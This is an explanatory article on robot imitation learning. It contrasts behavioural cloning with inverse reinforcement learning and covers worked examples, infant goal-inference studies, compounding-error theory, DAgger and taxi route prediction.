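# Learning from human intent and learning from human behaviour in robotics

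## Two ways for a robot to learn from what people do

In imitation learning, a robot learns a skill from examples given by an expert, usually a person. Engineers use it for tasks that are easier to show than to specify. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out that a hand-written objective is hard to get right and that a robot may exploit flaws in it, while learning by trial and error can be costly or unsafe. A robot can also use recordings of past human behaviour to learn to predict what people will do next, which it needs to do when it shares a road or a kitchen with them.

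For either purpose, designers must decide what the robot should learn from the recordings. It can learn the actions themselves, as a direct mapping from situations to what people did in them. Or it can infer the goal behind the actions, then plan or predict from that goal. The two approaches tend to give the same answer in scenes that closely resemble the recordings and different answers when the scene changes.

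### A drink, a laptop and two routes

Suppose a person carries a drink across a room to a table. The direct route is 1 m long and passes beside an open laptop. The person takes a 1.5 m route that stays well clear of the laptop, and does so ten times while two robots watch. Each recorded trip is a *demonstration*, a sequence of situations and the actions the person took in them.

One robot learns a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. Its rule is in effect "take the long route". Fitting a policy to demonstrations without assuming anything about goals is called behavioural cloning. The other robot learns a *reward function*, a score for situations and actions that represents what the person is trying to achieve. Its reward function penalises both distance and carrying a drink near a laptop, so it has learned something closer to "keep drinks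 away from laptops". Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

If someone moves the laptop beside the long route, the copying robot carries the drink past it. The goal-inferring robot scores both routes again and takes the direct one, which is now safer as well as shorter. If someone removes the laptop, the copying robot still makes the unnecessary detour, while the goal-inferring robot walks straight to the table. Yet both robots reproduce all ten demonstrations perfectly, so no test on those recordings could have distinguished them.

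The goal-inferring robot gets its advantage from an extra assumption, the *intent model*, which is the rule that links a person's goal to their actions. In the simplest version, the person always picks the route with the higher score. Suppose a route's score is minus its length in metres, with a further penalty *w* if it passes the laptop. The direct route then scores −1 − *w* and the long route −1.5. If the person picks the long route, *w* must be greater than 0.5, meaning that they consider passing the laptop worse than walking an extra half-metre. This inequality applies to any room, so it implies that the person would accept a detour of up to half a metre to avoid a laptop anywhere. It does not determine whether they would accept a detour of two metres.

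The recordings alone do not show that the laptop mattered. The person may like walking by the window, or may be avoiding a loose rug next to the laptop. Gammelli and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed because many reward functions can lead to the same best policy. The robot in the example settled on the laptop partly because its designer had listed laptops, but not rugs or windows, among the things a person might care about.

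Learners that fit the same data can act differently in new situations because they differ in *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learner uses to choose among explanations that fit its data equally well. The copying robot assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. If the laptop has moved by a metre, the room is still mostly the same, so the robot does what it did before. The goal-inferring robot assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed while the best way to satisfy them varies. Gammelli and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no example to follow at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that looks for features that explain the expert's choice of routes may learn to prefer roads with higher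 speed limits or fewer stop signs, and it can apply that preference anywhere in the city.

A copying robot could learn to steer around the laptop without inferring what the person wanted, if the laptop's position were one of the policy's inputs and the demonstrations showed the laptop in many places. The robot in the example has difficulty because all ten demonstrations came from one arrangement of the room.

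### Learning the task and predicting people

A robot that learns to serve drinks and a robot that learns to stay out of a waiter's way might use the same recordings of waiters. The serving robot should do what the waiter was trying to do and ignore any spills. The other robot has to predict what the waiter will do, so it should expect spills about as often as they happen. An intent model that treats people as more competent than they are may therefore do little harm to the serving robot, but considerably more to the one that predicts behaviour.

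Gammelli and colleagues note that the best policy for a human expert may not be the best one for a robot with different dynamics or capabilities. For example, a wide robot may not fit through a gap that a person used, so copying the person's route would not work, but the robot could still use a reward function to plan its own route. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it forecasts the movements of a human body.

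Copying actions and inferring goals correspond to two models of the human that a robot can use for prediction. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), describes both. A *black-box human model* predicts a person's actions without assuming that the person pursues a goal. Engineers fit this model, for instance a neural network, to data. The alternative is what psychologists call a theory of mind, a set of assumptions about how another agent decides. In the paper's version, the robot assumes that the person is optimising a reward function and learns the weights of that function from data.

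People also react to the robot, which makes their behaviour harder to predict. A driver may slow down when a robot car edges into the lane, and the car can plan the merge well only if it predicts this. Recordings that contain only gentle encounters will not show this reaction. This is a case of *covariate shift*, in which a learner meets situations distributed differently from those in its training data. The moved laptop is another case, caused by a change in the room. The learner can also cause covariate shift itself. Small errors lead a robot into situations that the expert never entered, and a robot that plans with a model of human behaviour creates encounters that were missing from the model's training data.

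One remedy is to collect *on-policy data*, data gathered while the learner itself is acting. The serving robot could attempt the trip while a person notes the right action at each point. This remedy is less attractive for a robot that predicts people because, as Swamy and colleagues observe, the robot must interact with real people while its model of them is still poor. That raises safety concerns and may discourage people from using it.

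In *‘Obsessed with goals’*, the psychologists Csibra and Gergely identify the same two main functions in the human tendency to see behaviour as goal-directed: predicting actions as they unfold and learning from other people.

### What a strong assumption saves and what it costs

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a learner into three terms:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

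Variance is the error that comes from which examples the learner happened to receive. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error caused by the learner's assumptions, which would remain even if its predictions were averaged over all the sets of examples it might have received. Noise is whatever no learner could predict. A flexible learner can represent almost any behaviour, so its bias is low, but it needs many examples before its variance falls. A restrictive learner has fewer possibilities to tell apart, so its variance falls quickly, but if its assumptions exclude the way people really act, it keeps a bias that more examples do not remove.

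Suppose the laptop in the drink scene can stand in any of twenty places. A copying robot that treated each place separately would need at least twenty demonstrations, and more if the person were inconsistent. A practical policy generalises between neighbouring places and so needs fewer, but it still has to learn the pattern of detours from examples. The goal-inferring robot has to estimate only one number, *w*, and one demonstration rules out every value below 0.5.

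But perhaps the person takes the long route out of habit and ignores the laptop. The copying robot's crude rule, "take the long route", is then exactly right, while the intent model is *misspecified*, meaning that its assumptions don't match the way people really act. With the laptop beside the direct route, the person's choice implies that *w* is greater than 0.5, as before. With the laptop beside the long route, the long route scores −1.5 − *w* and the direct route −1, so the same choice implies that *w* is less than −0.5. No value of *w* satisfies both conditions. If the robot allows for some human error, it can still settle on a compromise, but the compromise will predict the person badly in at least one of the two arrangements, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not help.

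A designer could fix the intent model by adding a preference for the long route to the list of things a person might care about. But each addition makes the model more flexible, so the robot needs more data to tell the possibilities apart. With a long enough list, the reward function could fit nearly any behaviour, and assuming that people have a goal would then barely reduce the data the robot needs.

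Which approach works better therefore depends on how wrong the assumption is and how much data the robot has. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models will, on average, overtake goal-based ones once they have enough data. They add that the source of the data matters as well as the amount. A robot that copies people may learn less from a large set of recordings made in one arrangement of the room than from a small set covering many arrangements.

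### Where the intent assumption comes from

The idea that actions reveal goals because people act efficiently comes from outside robotics, and developmental psychologists have found something like it in infants. Gergely's keynote address to roboticists, *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, describes an experiment that closely resembles the scene with the laptop. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed two endings, one in which the small circle made its familiar jump over empty space and one in which it went straight to the large circle, a movement the infants had not seen before. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, which researchers in this field take as a sign of surprise.

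A learner that had only memorised the movement should have shown the opposite pattern. A control group makes it unlikely that the infants just found the jump more fun to watch. Infants in that group first saw the same jumps with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing, and they later looked equally long at both endings. Infants seem to have expected a particular route only when the circle's earlier movement had made sense as a way of reaching the goal.

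Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, explain such findings by a "principle of rational action", according to which infants assume that an action serves to bring about an end state by the most efficient means available in the situation. On their account, one-year-olds can do this without a concept of beliefs or desires. They relate the action, the end state and the physical constraints, and can infer any one of the three from the other two.

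Infants also use goals to decide what to copy. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds in four groups of ten, using five unfamiliar, lab-built objects. These included a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard at the ends and a box with a button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. One group saw an adult complete the intended act with each object. Another saw the adult try and fail three times, with a hand slipping off the dumbbell or the stick missing the button. The adult did not mark the failure with words or facial expressions. Of the two control groups, one saw no demonstration, and the other saw an adult handle the objects with no evident purpose. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

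| What the children saw | Trials in which they performed the intended act |
|---|---|
| Completed acts | 38 of 50 (76%) |
| Failed attempts only | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| No demonstration | 24% |
| Handling without purpose | 20% |

Children who had seen only failures did as well as children who had seen successes, with no statistically significant difference in speed. A robot that copied the adult's movements would have learned to let its hand slip off the dumbbell.

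In a second experiment, with sixty other children and only the dumbbell, half watched a person fail to pull it apart and half watched a mechanical device with pincers make closely matched movements. Of those who had watched the person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds see goals behind the behaviour of people but not of inanimate objects. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the results for the animated circles, which had no human features, although the work with circles measured looking time and Meltzoff measured re-enactment.

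Infants also copy movements. Nine of the ten children who had watched the adult handle the objects without purpose reproduced at least one of those arbitrary movements, compared with two of the thirty children in the other groups. Gergely reports that 14-month-olds weigh how efficient an unfamiliar action was for the adult, and how efficient it would be for themselves, before they either imitate it or reach the same goal in their own way.

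Cognitive scientists later turned the principle into mathematics. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, modelled an observer who infers an agent's goal and uses it to predict what the agent will do when the surroundings change. The same three researchers developed the idea and tested it on adults in a longer paper. There, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from a model of planning in which every step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal, and in which the agent usually, but not always, takes the best step. They then run the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

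P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The first factor on the right, the intent model, is high when the observed actions would be an efficient way to reach the goal. In the drink scene, a detour is unlikely if the person only wants to reach the table quickly, but likely if they also want to protect the laptop. The second factor, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before anyone acted. The method depends heavily on the prior because a few movements are usually compatible with many goals. Baker and colleagues compared versions of the model with people's judgements of animated agents moving through simple mazes, and found quantitative support for approximately rational inference in that setting.

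Their working model assumes that the agent always knows its surroundings, a simplification that matters for robots. If a person carries a drink past a laptop without noticing the laptop, a robot that relies on such a model will conclude that the person does not mind having drinks near laptops. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, treat this as a general issue. In their review, a reward function represents what an agent desires, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its beliefs, so an observer who gets the beliefs wrong may misread the desires.

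This research doesn't settle how a robot should model people. The infant studies and the maze experiments concern how observers interpret actions, and observers could share a convenient theory of human behaviour that is partly false. Whether people choose routes or drive in an approximately rational way is a separate empirical question. Swamy and colleagues accept the evidence that humans may assume one another to be approximately rational, but write that "it is not at all clear that robots ought to as well". A robot may have recordings of far more examples of a narrow task than any infant has seen, but far less of the background knowledge that lets an infant guess which goals are plausible.

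## Learning a policy directly from human actions

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use recordings of people. It treats imitation as supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with correct answers. Each example is a recorded situation, and the action the person took next counts as the correct answer.

### From recordings to a policy

Engineers first cut every demonstration into pairs (*s*, *a*), where *s* is what the robot's sensors would report at one moment and *a* is what the person did next. A 20-second trip with the drink, sampled five times a second, gives 100 pairs, and ten trips give 1,000. The engineers then choose a family of policies, nowadays usually a neural network, and adjust its parameters to minimise

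loss = −Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gives the recorded action, and the sum runs over all pairs. A recorded action with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. If the person went left nine times and right once in situations that look identical to the policy, the loss is lowest when the policy gives left a probability of 0.9 and right a probability of 0.1.

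To run the fitted policy, the robot reads its sensors, draws an action from π, carries it out and starts again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes this basic version and a variant that nearly all large robot-learning projects now use. In the variant, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out part or all of it before consulting the policy again.

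This procedure does not distinguish purposeful actions from slips. If a waiter bumps into a chair on one trip in ten, a policy that fits the recordings perfectly will bump into it about as often. Engineers can discard failed trips, but the successful ones still contain hesitations, habits and clumsy movements, and training pushes the policy to reproduce all of them.

### Using the policy to predict people

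A black-box human model can be the same kind of policy, fitted in the same way, but the robot queries it while planning instead of carrying out its actions.

Suppose a robot car's planner is deciding how to merge in front of another driver. It considers several manoeuvres, such as edging in now or waiting. For each one, it gives the model the positions and speeds of both cars and samples one of the driver's likely actions from the model's output. It then moves both cars forward a fraction of a second in simulation and queries the model again. It repeats these steps for a few simulated seconds and scores the outcome. After running more simulations with other random samples, it chooses the manoeuvre with the best average score.

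In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues say that fitting a policy directly to human actions works well when data are abundant and new situations resemble the old ones, and they cite highway driving as a success. When data are limited or the situations differ, they argue, a model needs stronger assumptions about how people choose.

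A planner that uses such a model chooses the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to choose manoeuvres for which the model's predictions are too favourable. For example, if no driver in the recordings was ever cut off at close range, the loss never penalised the model for predicting that such a driver would brake in time.

### Why small errors can compound

Suppose the fitted policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the person visited. If every step were a separate exam question, a task of *T* steps would bring εT mistakes on average. But each action helps determine the next situation. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the robot somewhere the recordings don't cover, and it then gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake falls on any given step with probability at most ε. A first mistake at step 1 spoils *T* steps, one at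 step 2 spoils *T* − 1, and so on, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

The worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task. If ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is one in a thousand, a 100-step task would bring 0.1 mistakes on average if errors did not affect later steps, and about 4.9 in the worst case. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the average to 0.2 and raises the worst case to almost 19. The same applies to a model of human behaviour inside a planner, because each predicted action changes the situation from which the model makes its next prediction.

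*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard form of the result. If the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1, the cloned policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most ε*T*², and in some problems the excess does grow quadratically. The paper also shows the effect in a racing game whose track floats in space. A person demonstrated the steering, and a linear policy learned to reproduce it from the image. More laps of demonstration did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and gave the policy little information about how to recover from a mistake. In the game *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned controller often got stuck when it was right against one.

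### Corrections while the robot acts

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects on-policy data. The robot first learns a policy from ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation the robot reaches. The engineers add these situation-action pairs to all the earlier data, fit a new policy and repeat the process.

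If the final policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert could recover in a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If one mistake raises the cost of every later step, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain cloning.

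After 15 rounds of one lap each in the racing game, DAgger had produced a policy that never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the best version of DAgger travelled about 3,000 units per stage after 20 rounds, clearly further than plain cloning. The average stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

DAgger demands a lot of the expert. In the Mario experiment, each round added 5,000 situations to label, and the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Labelling that many would tire a human expert, who also has to say how they would steer while the car goes somewhere else. The car must also drive with a poor policy in the early rounds, although DAgger allows the expert to share control at that stage. A model that predicts people doesn't need an expert to label its data, since the person's actual reaction is the right answer, but the robot has to be there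 to provoke that reaction.

Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) lets a person watch the robot and take over when something is going wrong, and the robot learns from the person's actions during those takeovers. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) points out that this supervision is still tiring, because the person has to watch throughout, work out where the robot is heading and react at once. Each correction applies only to the situation in which it occurred, so the robot may repeat the mistake a moment later and need the same correction again.

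Their method displays the robot's predicted path, assuming it keeps repeating its current action. The person takes over if the path ends badly. The robot clones the person's actions, as in HG-DAgger, and also learns from the situations it was predicted to reach without help. For each of the next *L* predicted situations, the training data label the person's action as preferable to the robot's. When a person corrects a car drifting towards the edge of the road, the car therefore also learns how to act closer to the edge, without having to go there.

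The extra lessons are based on the assumption that a correction that is right at one moment will still be right a few steps later. If *L* is too small, the lessons miss the dangerous situations, and if it is too large, they include steering that no longer fits. Cai and colleagues report near-optimal policies with fewer demonstrations and less monitoring in simulated driving and manipulation, with both trained networks and real people as experts. The method learns a policy directly, without inferring a reward function.

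### When compounding is milder or worse

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and later work has narrowed the conditions under which it applies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert need only grow in proportion to *T* if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and the chosen family of policies contains the expert's. Their proof relies on the logarithmic loss, which adds up over a whole recording. A policy with a low loss is therefore likely to reproduce the entire trip without deviating, which an analysis of one step at a time misses. Under these conditions, online corrections bring no improvement in general without further assumptions about the policies. When the expert is inconsistent, quadratic growth can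 still be unavoidable.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using computer-trained experts. After they adjusted scores for task length, the cloned policies did no worse on longer tasks. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports a different pattern for learners that observe less than the experts they copy. Cloning did well on a simulated walker but was clearly suboptimal on a humanoid and a dog, where its losses grew strongly with task length. The paper suggests that the more fundamental cause is misspecification, which here means that the learner's policies cannot represent the expert's behaviour. This is common when the expert is a person, who sees and remembers things that the robot's inputs leave out.

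Robots also differ from game players in that their actions are continuous. A policy can hardly ever choose exactly the right steering angle, whereas it can press exactly the right button. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that these small inaccuracies can make error grow faster than quadratically. They constructed problems in which the expert is smooth and consistent, and the machine is stable, so the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. Even so, for any learner restricted to simple, smooth policies, the error in execution can grow by 5% per step, or about 130-fold over 100 steps, until it reaches a ceiling.

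The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine steady but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell which machine the robot has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not imitate the expert. The result covers any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns such a policy, including inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction with the environment. A learner with a model of how the machine responded to its controls could restrict itself to policies that keep the machine steady. So a robot that infers goals also needs a good model of its own movements to avoid the problem.

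Simchowitz and colleagues found that action chunks and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, reduced the error in simulation. They also proved that simple cloning works if the demonstrations include enough small departures from the ideal path. Dividing continuous actions into a finite set of options can also help under certain conditions. Cao and Xie (2026) show in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the resulting rounding errors grow only polynomially with the length of the task if the machine is stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

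The benefit of action chunks may come largely from their use of older information. Lazzati and colleagues compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. In their theoretical analysis, both reduce the worst-case compounding of errors by the same amount, because the robot had less time to drift off course before the earlier observation. In simulated manipulation tasks, delayed policies sometimes did better than chunks and sometimes much worse.

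| Tasks | One action at a time | Action chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (average of 90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

*Success rates reported by Lazzati and colleagues.*

They attribute the remaining advantage of chunks to averaging, since a policy that predicts chunks learns to predict each action from several earlier moments.

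### Pauses and misleading cues

Pauses are another reason, besides compounding errors, why policies that act one step at a time do badly. In one of the Libero tasks, the person reaches for a drawer handle, pauses for several steps and then pulls. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current observation doesn't show when the pause should end. Suppose the person always waits ten steps. A policy that receives only the current scene is trained on ten "wait" examples for every "pull", so it learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step. It will sometimes pull at once, and in about one run in seven it will wait more than twenty steps. If the robot always took the most likely action instead, it would never pull.

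Researchers call behaviour like this non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the past as well as the present situation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found that non-Markovian behaviour mattered more than compounding error in a simulated furniture-assembly task. Compounding error strongly affected how often the robot should consult its policy when they trained on 100 demonstrations, but had only a modest effect with 200 to 1,000. Policies with a short memory often lined up a table leg again and again without inserting it. Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, reduced basic failures such as missed insertions but did not eliminate the repeated realigning, because the corrections contained the same kind of history-dependent behaviour.

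Zeng and colleagues found that giving the policy a longer memory works if there is enough data. With 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert that imitated human pauses and hesitations, their best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory one. Lazzati and colleagues, who had 50 demonstrations per task, say that policies that use the full history usually perform very poorly. The two findings are compatible, because a longer history gives the policy many more possible inputs to learn about and so requires more data.

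Giving a policy more information also gives it more opportunities to rely on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a driver's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but when it drives the car, the light comes on only after it has braked. Past actions can mislead a policy in the same way. In recordings of smooth movement, the last action predicts the next one very well, so a robot that has stopped may stay where it is. According to Zeng and colleagues, causal confusion is why most cloned policies use no more than one or two recent camera frames.

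More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the braking coincide in all of them. On-policy data can separate the two. If the car approaches a pedestrian with the light off and a person marks "brake" as the right action, the light no longer explains the data.

A model that only forecasts other people's actions can often use such cues safely. For example, a car predicting what the driver ahead will do should use that driver's brake lights. A cue becomes unreliable when the robot's own behaviour changes how the cue relates to the action.

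### What a black box assumes

A black-box model has an inductive bias too, even though it assumes nothing about goals. Part of that bias comes from the form of its output. Suppose half the demonstrators pass a chair on the left and half on the right. If the engineers model the steering angle as a bell curve of fixed width, minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the squared error, so the policy learns the average angle and steers the robot into the chair. A policy that can represent two peaks avoids this.

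The inputs matter just as much. A policy that receives only the robot's position in the room cannot respond to a laptop. One that receives the distance and direction to the nearest laptop can represent the rule "turn away from laptops", which works wherever the laptop is. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from other data, has a similar influence. A network that has already learned to recognise laptops in many photographs may treat a laptop on the left and one on the right as similar, while a network without pretraining treats them as two different patterns of pixels.

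Suppose the policy in the drink scene is linear, like the one in the racing game, and its inputs include the laptop's coordinates in the room. These coordinates never vary in the ten demonstrations, so the policy can fit the data equally well with any weights on them. Ross and colleagues penalised large weights when fitting their steering policy, and such a penalty here would set the weights on the laptop's coordinates to zero. The policy would then ignore the laptop and carry the drink past it on the long route. A neural network that works from camera images may do the same, or the unfamiliar image may lead it to produce a movement that appears in none of the demonstrations, after which its errors can compound.

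A policy that is given the distance to the laptop can learn a better rule, but it may not. In ten trips through the same room, "turn when the laptop is a metre ahead" and "turn at the edge of the rug" produce the same movements. More varied demonstrations would distinguish the two rules, and so would DAgger, if someone moved the laptop during training and the person corrected the robot as it approached. If the laptop moves only after training, the robot's behaviour depends on which rule it happened to learn.

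## Inferring the goal behind human actions

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings as behavioural cloning, but the designer first lists what the person might care about, such as walking distance and passing a laptop. The robot then looks for how much each concern must have mattered to the person to best explain what they did.

### From recordings to a plan

The designer begins by choosing features, which are measurable quantities that might matter to the person, and writes the reward as a weighted sum:

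r(*s*, *a*) = θ · φ(*s*, *a*)

Here φ(*s*, *a*) lists the features of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and θ lists their weights, which the robot has to learn. Adding up the features along a route ζ gives its feature totals Φ(ζ), so the route scores θ · Φ(ζ). In the drink scene, the totals are the route's length in metres and the number of laptops passed, and the weights are −1 and −*w*. Real tasks need more features. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot arm that learned to hold a cup upright and not move it above electronics. Its reward had about 95 yes-or-no features describing, for example, distances to objects, the angle of the gripper and whether an object was electronic.

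The designer also needs an intent model. Rather than assume that the person always takes the best option, many methods assume that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, so that better options are likelier but not certain:

P(ζ | θ) = exp(β θ · Φ(ζ)) / Σ exp(β θ · Φ(ζ′))

The sum runs over every route ζ′ that the person could have taken. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person is assumed to choose better routes. At β = 0 all routes are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best one.

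For each candidate θ, the robot computes the behaviour that the intent model predicts. The number of routes through a city grows exponentially with their length, so *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) avoids listing them all. Its algorithm works backwards from the destination and calculates, for each situation, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue. The probability of an action is its share of that sum. A second pass, forwards from the start, gives the expected number of visits to each situation and therefore the expected feature totals.

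The robot then adjusts θ to make the demonstrations more probable, recomputes the predictions and repeats until θ stops changing. A robot that is learning the task then uses θ to search for the highest-scoring route in whatever room it is in. A robot that predicts people puts θ back into the intent model, so it predicts that they will sometimes take the worse route.

### The drink example in numbers

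Suppose the robot considers only two values, *w* = 0 (the person doesn't care about the laptop) and *w* = 1 (passing it is as bad as walking an extra metre). It gives them equal prior probability and assumes β = 4.

| | Reward of the short route | Reward of the long route | Probability that the person takes the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 11.9% |
| *w* = 1 | −2 | −1.5 | 88.1% |

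The robot sees the person take the long route once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that *w* = 1 rises from 50% to

0.5 × 0.881 / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 88.1%

A second sighting raises it to 98.2%. Each sighting multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

The strength of this evidence depends on β. With β = 1, one sighting would raise the probability only to 62.2%, because someone who chooses this unreliably might well take the long route for no reason. If the robot assumed perfect choices, one sighting would prove that *w* = 1, and a later trip past the laptop would then leave neither value of *w* possible. With β = 4, that trip would only cancel out one earlier sighting.

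To plan, the robot can use the average value of *w*, which here equals the probability that *w* = 1. In another room, where avoiding a laptop adds 0.95 m, the robot would walk past the laptop after one sighting (0.881 is less than 0.95) and make the detour after two (0.982 is more).

Now someone moves the laptop beside the long route. Under *w* = 1, the short route scores −1 and the long route −2.5, so the robot takes the short one, although it has never seen anyone do so. Under *w* = 0, the scores are −1 and −1.5, so the robot would make the same choice and doesn't need to settle the value of *w* first. The choice does depend on the designer's assumption that people dislike distance and have no attachment to the long route. After two sightings, a robot predicting the person's route would give the short one a probability of 99.5%.

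### Matching feature totals

If *w* can take any value, the robot can fit it step by step. For the Boltzmann formula, the direction in which to change the weights is simple:

change in θ ∝ observed feature totals − predicted feature totals

Both totals are averages per trip. Suppose the person takes the long route on nine trips out of ten, and so passes the laptop 0.1 times per trip. At *w* = 0, the intent model predicts 0.88 passes, so the robot raises the penalty until the prediction falls to 0.1, at *w* ≈ 1.05. If the person took the long route on all ten trips, no finite penalty would bring the prediction to zero, and *w* would keep growing unless the designer discouraged large weights.

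The estimate of *w* also depends on β. If the designer had assumed β = 2, the same ten trips would give *w* ≈ 1.6, and β = 8 would give *w* ≈ 0.77. The designer could estimate β from the person's choices in the same room without the laptop, because the two routes would then differ only in length.

Ziebart and colleagues instead started with the matching rule, requiring the predicted feature totals to equal the observed ones. Many probability distributions over routes satisfy this requirement, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the requirement allows, adding no further preferences. This distribution follows the Boltzmann formula, with β absorbed into the weights.

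If the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a robot that matches the person's totals earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this to guarantee performance close to the expert's, even if the robot never recovers the expert's reward function. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the robot keeps a list of policies and looks for weights under which the expert beats all of them by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is negligible. The guarantee applies to the setting of the demonstrations. For example, in a room without laptops, a robot that matched the person's average route length would still walk 1.5 m.

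### Predicting taxi drivers' routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They modelled the road network as more than 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 totals, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They assumed that the weights on these totals did not depend on the destination, so every trip helped predict trips to other destinations. After discarding unusable trips, they fitted the weights on 20% of the rest and tested them on 7,403 others, giving each model the start and destination.

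| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the route correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Boltzmann choice among whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-margin model finds weights that make the demonstrated routes score clearly better than the alternatives, and gives no probabilities. The models in the last two rows differ in whether they apply the Boltzmann rule at each junction or to whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. Applying the rule at each junction gives the separate route a 50% probability and the other two 25% each, whereas applying it to whole routes gives each a third. Applying it at each junction can therefore make the best route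 less probable than a worse one, simply because of how the roads branch.

Much of the accuracy in this experiment came from assuming that drivers take an efficient route to a known destination. The fastest-route model, which learned no preferences from the drivers, predicted 72.4% of the average route. Learning the weights added about six percentage points. The experiment doesn't show whether inferring goals works better than copying, because all the models assumed that the driver was trying to reach the destination efficiently.

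### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, is a variant that doesn't need a list of features. A classifier learns to distinguish the person's situation-action pairs from the robot's. The robot uses the classifier's output as a temporary reward and practises making its behaviour harder to distinguish from the person's. The two take turns improving until, ideally, the robot takes each action in each situation as often as the person does and the classifier does no better than chance.

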